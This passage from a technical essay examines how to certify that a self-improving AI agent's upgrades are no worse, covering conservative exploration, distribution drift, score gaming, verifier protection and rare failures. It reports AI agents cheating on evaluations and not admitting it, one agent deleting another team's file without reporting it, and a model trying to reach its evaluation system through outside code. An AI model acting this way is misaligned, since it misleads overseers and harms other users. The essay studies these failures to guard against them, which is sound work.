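More data would not have helped, because even with exact scores, the rule accepted no edits at a tolerance of 0.05. It isn't clear how much of this stall comes from being trapped in a local optimum, though. If every version with a higher average breaks the limit on some category, the rule is correctly rejecting them.

### Spending past gains on exploration

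Instead of limiting the loss of each version, an agent can limit the total loss so far. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this for a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. Their example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind the revenue that the old version would have earned. If $\lambda$ is the permitted fraction, the budget after $t$ runs is

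$$Z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} J(\pi_k) - (1-\lambda)\, t\, J(\pi_{\text{baseline}})$$

and it must never fall below zero. With a baseline of 0.6 and $\lambda = 0.1$, each run of the baseline adds 0.06 to the budget. A run of an untested version could earn nothing and use up 0.54, so the agent saves for nine runs to pay for one experiment. If it discovers a version worth 0.9, each further run of that version adds 0.36, and the agent can explore much faster.

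The simplest strategy is to run the baseline until the budget covers all the exploration the agent will ever do. This can multiply the total reward lost through learning by a factor of about $1/(\lambda J(\pi_{\text{baseline}}))$, which is 17 here. Wu, Shariff and colleagues instead let a standard bandit algorithm pick the most promising option. The agent uses that option if a lower confidence bound on the resulting budget is at least zero, and otherwise runs the baseline. Caution then adds to the lost reward instead of multiplying it, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this addition in the worst case.

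*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports experiments in which an ordinary bandit algorithm broke the limit early on, when it explored most. The conservative algorithms gave up some reward to stay within it.

A bandit algorithm compares complete versions, so in the writer and reader example it can try the new pair without first adopting the bad intermediate versions. But the number of versions to try is still a problem. With the budget above, trying each of 4,950 pairs once could take 44,550 runs of the baseline.

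When actions have lasting effects, returning to the baseline policy may not refill the budget immediately, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. For example, an experiment may have left the system in a poor state from which even the baseline earns little reward for a while.

A limit on the total loss is also the wrong requirement when good results cannot make up for bad ones. For example, a year of well-controlled glucose does not make a dangerous low acceptable. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) considers a stricter requirement that applies to each run separately.

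Some exploration is possible even then, if the limit applies to the expected return of each run. In the two-state example, suppose the agent's expected loss may be at most 0.01 per run, and all it knows about the new action is that its reward cannot be below zero. It can try the new action in state 2 with probability 1/60 in each run, because the largest possible expected loss is then 0.6/60 = 0.01. After 6,000 runs it will have about 100 results, enough to learn that the new action is much better than stopping. With a tolerance of zero, it could never go to state 2 and would need a sandbox or another source of evidence to find the improvement.

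## When the certificate does not cover what matters

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions about the world, the score, the test and the set of candidates. If one of these assumptions fails, an upgrade can pass a correctly run test and still make the agent worse. More data of the same kind will only raise the statistical confidence in the wrong conclusion.

### A world that changes after the test

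A test on last year's patients certifies an upgrade for this year's patients only if the two groups are alike. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the mix of tasks changes by 0.03 in total variation. The average score of any unchanged version can then fall by up to 0.03. Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated drift from the gains that their tests guarantee. Ten upgrades with a guaranteed gain of 0.01 each add up to 0.10, but if the tasks also drift by 0.01 per upgrade, none of the guaranteed gain remains.

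Repeatedly scoring the same version on fresh data reveals harmful drift as a falling average. Choosing an approval rule for a drifting population is harder. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, studied this problem for medical software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates. Feng points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of tests work only if all the data come from the same distribution. Other methods allow for arbitrary, even hostile, changes, but over realistic periods their bounds are too wide to be useful. They also guarantee only that the software does nearly as well as the best sequence of proposed updates, which may itself be poor.

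Feng's own method assumes that the population can change, even in response to the software, but only by a limited amount. In the simplest case, no model's average loss can rise by more than a known amount $V$ from one period to the next. The method weights a family of approval rules, from cautious to optimistic, by how well they have done on recent monitoring data. The software may also abstain from a prediction at a fixed cost $c$, such as the cost of asking a doctor. The average loss over all periods is then at most $c + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a margin the user chooses. In simulations and on real data, the method learned to abstain when performance often dropped and to approve good updates quickly when the data were stable.

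With an abstention cost of 0.15 and a margin of 0.02, the limit is 0.17. Software's average loss could double from 0.08 to 0.16 without violating it, so the guarantee is much weaker than a promise to do no worse than the incumbent. The method also requires a value for $V$, which past data can suggest but not prove. It requires the correct answer for every monitored case as well. Feng excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

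### Environments that react to the upgrade

Sometimes the upgrade itself changes the environment. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car do not show how they behave when it accelerates. Each new driving policy changes pedestrians' behaviour, so the data that justified the policy may no longer apply once the car uses it.

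Their method starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe. It runs this policy and measures a distance $q$ such that, in 95% of runs, say, the pedestrian stays within $q$ of a predicted path. Before it changes the policy, it widens the safety margin by the largest reaction that the change could cause:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta \cdot (\text{largest change in the car's controls})$$

The constant $\beta$ is an upper bound on how strongly pedestrians react. If $q$ is 1.2 metres, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the controls change by at most 0.4, the new margin is 1.4 metres. The car then drives under the new policy, and the method measures $q$ again. A large update needs a wide margin, which may rule out the behaviour that made the update attractive. Smaller updates reduce this risk but require more runs in total, because at 95% confidence the formula for $q$ requires at least 600 runs of each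 version.

The weak point is $\beta$, which exists only if a small change by the car causes at most a proportionally small change by the pedestrian. A person who suddenly decides to wait instead of crossing may violate this condition. Cai and colleagues face the same difficulty with users who change what they ask of an agent after an upgrade, because their correction requires a limit on this reaction before anyone deploys the new version. In both cases, setting the limit requires knowledge of people's behaviour that the test does not supply.

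### Scores that rise without the ability

A certificate covers the score, which may differ from the goal behind it. Suppose the incumbent solves 50% of its tasks and never cheats. A candidate solves only 45%, but on a fifth of the tasks it fails to solve, it tricks the automatic check into recording a success. Its score is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56. With enough data, the candidate will pass any valid test of the score, although its real success rate is 0.05 lower than the incumbent's.

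Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

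A model's score can depend mostly on how cheating is counted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable. An honest incumbent with a horizon of 15 hours would be better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the stricter count, but a gate that relied on the automatic scores would replace the incumbent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

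If scores depend this much on how the evaluator treats suspicious runs, someone has to inspect those runs. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it tested. Asking the models was an unreliable check, because they did not consistently admit the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI relies on an automated monitor and manual review of the transcripts, and expects both to become less effective as models become more capable.

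*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. A user could then cap the measured cheating rate with a Seldonian constraint. An agent that avoids the planted shortcuts may still find others, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

A limit on the gap between score and real value would restore part of the guarantee. If no version's average score differs from its real value by more than 0.02, a certified gain of 0.05 in score means a real gain of at least 0.05 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.01. Cai and colleagues use such a limit to extend their guarantee from reward to user benefit. The limit must allow for ways of cheating that nobody has discovered yet.

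Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from coming back. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty. Vaid studied teammates, not successive versions of one agent, but an agent that bases its next proposals on a record of earlier ones may run the same risk. It seems safer to keep rejected cheats out of that record.

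### One version or the procedure that makes the next

A clinic that tests a trained controller has evidence about that controller, but if it installs a training program that will produce a new controller every month, it needs evidence about the program. Wu and colleagues define one observation of a finished model as a fresh task on which the test scores both the candidate and the incumbent. For a training procedure, one observation is a fresh run of both the candidate and incumbent procedures, with a comparison of the models they produce.

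In their image-classifier experiment, each test took about half a minute, while training one copy took about 23 minutes. Under the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a gain of 0.10 requires about 1,800 paired trials. If each trial consists of two training runs, this takes about 58 days on the same machine. A test that uses the measured variance would need far fewer trials if training gives consistent results. With either test, the certificate covers only the procedure's average result. A particular run may still produce a bad model, so each new model needs its own test.

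A no-worse upgrade can also spoil the upgrades that follow. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first upgrade succeeds, but the upgraded agent can then no longer produce any modification that meets the requirements. Less extreme cases are easy to imagine:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance now (incumbent 0.70) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Share of its proposals that are good upgrades | 1% | 10% |
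| Expected performance after 50 proposals, at 0.01 per good upgrade | 0.735 | 0.76 |

On a test of current performance, A scores higher. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would account for the later upgrades, but Wu and colleagues state that their statistical certificate does not.

One could estimate and compare how often each version proposes good upgrades, but the estimates are imprecise. When Cai and colleagues evaluated 96 modifications from one method, 38.5% appeared to meet their target, with a 90% interval from 13.5% to 64.6%, so a fall by half could easily go unnoticed. A simpler precaution is to keep the old versions, so that the agent can return to one if good proposals become rare. Wu and colleagues note that restoring a version does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities missed.

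Other upgrades make their successors harder to check. A dosing controller that stops varying its doses may perform as well as before, but its log no longer contains evidence about other doses, so importance sampling cannot evaluate the next candidate. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) raises a related problem for agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code. A single accepted update may change several persistent parts of the agent, and if the log records the update as one unit, readers cannot tell which of those changes matter for safety later. Recording every part separately takes little effort. A clinic could similarly require each controller to keep a minimum of random variation, though this would somewhat reduce performance.

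### Upgrades that reach the verifier

All the theorems assume a fixed test. Sengupta observes that a self-evolving agent produces its own data, evaluator, components and range of possible behaviours, which violates the assumption behind most learning guarantees. Wu and colleagues point out that the statistical parts of Sengupta's design have proofs, but the design as a whole has not been proved safe.

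An edit can weaken the test without affecting how well the agent does its tasks. Suppose the agent uses the betting test described earlier and adopts a candidate when the stake reaches 20, which happens to a worthless candidate at most one time in 20. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises this limit to one in two, yet a test that tolerates small losses could approve the edit without making any error. An edit that resets the count of earlier tests is just as dangerous, because each reset starts a new error budget.

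Corrupted data can void a safety test even if the test itself is sound.

The standard reply is to keep the verifier where the agent cannot change it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a recent system built this way. The paper lists the system's safeguards as a fixed execution interface, a check that accepts only edits to the agent's own harness, isolated sandboxes, limited network access and a scan of test runs for cheating. All of these are outside the parts the agent can modify.

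Such a boundary has to withstand an agent that looks for ways around it. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to reach the evaluation system by writing and running code on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure design.

Sometimes the test does need to change, for instance because it no longer matches real-world results. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets an agent edit its local evaluator only when the evaluator's results diverge from those of a real-world evaluator, and treats such edits differently from edits to the agent's guidance. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions can block useful changes. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the verifier, since a certificate issued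 under the old rule does not cover the new one.

If a second gate approves changes to the first, the second gate needs protection too. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes this regress and does not claim to solve it. It lists three ways to protect a gate: make it unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or allow only changes that preserve the condition that makes the guarantee valid. For an agent in use today, outside enforcement seems the most practical, because its operators can check the gate without relying on the agent.

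### Candidate sets that keep growing

Wang and colleagues' main result concerns agents that enlarge the set of functions they can represent. In their example, an agent sorts readings into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any yes-or-no labels on 20 different readings, even labels from coin tosses, but it would predict the next toss no better than chance. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the old data, so an agent that judges itself by that fit has no reason to stop raising it.

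The capacity, or VC dimension, of a set of functions is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$, it is $d+1$. The guarantee is that, with enough data, a learner will with high confidence find a function nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever the distribution of cases. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the capacity of the set of all functions it could reach stays below some fixed limit.

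Checking each upgrade separately is not enough, because an agent that can move through infinitely many sets of functions may be able to fit anything, even if each set contains only one function and so has a capacity of zero.

They propose a rule that keeps every candidate inside a family of capacity at most $K$, which the user fixes before looking at the validation data. The rule accepts a candidate only if its error on $n$ validation cases is lower than the incumbent's by at least

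$$2\epsilon_V + \tau, \qquad \epsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\tau$ is the real improvement that the user requires. The formula for $\epsilon_V$ leaves out a constant. With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the error has to fall by about 0.07 plus $\tau$ if $K$ is 10, and by about 0.63 plus $\tau$ if $K$ is 1,000. In return, the agent may reuse the same validation data for any number of upgrades. If each one must cut the true error by 0.01 and at most 0.20 of error is avoidable, the agent can accept no more than 20.

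Despite the theorem, a test of a single candidate on fresh data remains valid, however large the set of possible candidates was. But the agent loses the assurance that its search will find a nearly optimal version, and it can no longer validly reuse old data as if they were new. A validation score that keeps rising while scores on fresh cases stay flat would be a sign of the problem.

An agent with limited memory has limited capacity. There are at most $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ programs of one megabyte, so their capacity as yes-or-no classifiers is at most 8 million. But with 10,000 validation cases, under the formula, the error would have to fall by more than 50, which is impossible because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In practice, capacity must therefore be limited to what the data can support. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often generalize much better than such worst-case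 bounds predict. They also leave open how to compute a useful limit for an agent that changes several parts at once.

### Rare disasters

Even if every assumption holds, a bound on the average return may not rule out a rare catastrophe. Suppose a new dosing controller causes a fatal overdose on one day in 10,000. The chance that a 1,000-day trial includes no overdose is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Across 10,000 patients, the same controller would cause one overdose a day on average. The table shows the chance of missing the problem in trials of different lengths. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with a failure-free trial, at 95% confidence.

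| Trial days | Chance of seeing no failure | Failure rate still plausible after none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

Wu and colleagues recorded no errors for their statistical Gödel machine in 2,000 numerical runs, but this result needs the same caution. They calculate that the true error rate could be as high as about 0.19%, or one run in 520.

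Showing that an upgrade has made a rare failure more common takes even more data. If the rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a standard comparison needs about 185,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level.

Such failures barely change the average return, even when the test includes them. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a disaster scores 0, one disaster in 10,000 runs lowers the average by at most 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.01, the disaster rate could rise to about one in 100 runs and the upgrade would still count as no worse.

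Giving disasters a much lower score makes the average more sensitive to them but the test much noisier. If a disaster scores −10,000, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 trials grows from 0.039 to about 390, which is far too wide to certify an ordinary improvement. Looking only at the worst 1% of runs has limited benefit, because that is just ten runs in a trial of 1,000, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs makes up only a hundredth of the worst 1%. Cai and colleagues also extend their condition to protect separate groups of tasks, but applying it to a limited sample would require further guarantees about the estimates.

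A restart distribution can also make testing more efficient by starting trials in dangerous states. Suppose the overdoses happen only after intense exercise, which occurs on one day in 1,000, and the controller gets the dose wrong on a tenth of those days. Starting all 1,000 simulated trials just after intense exercise would produce about 100 overdoses. This works only if somebody has thought to test exercise and the simulator represents its effects correctly.

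An insulin pump that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum protects patients without requiring an estimate of the failure rate. The controller must be unable to change or bypass the limit, which must be low enough to prevent an overdose without blocking doses that patients need. The limit does not protect against a controller that gives too little insulin, or one that gives a normal dose when the patient needs none.
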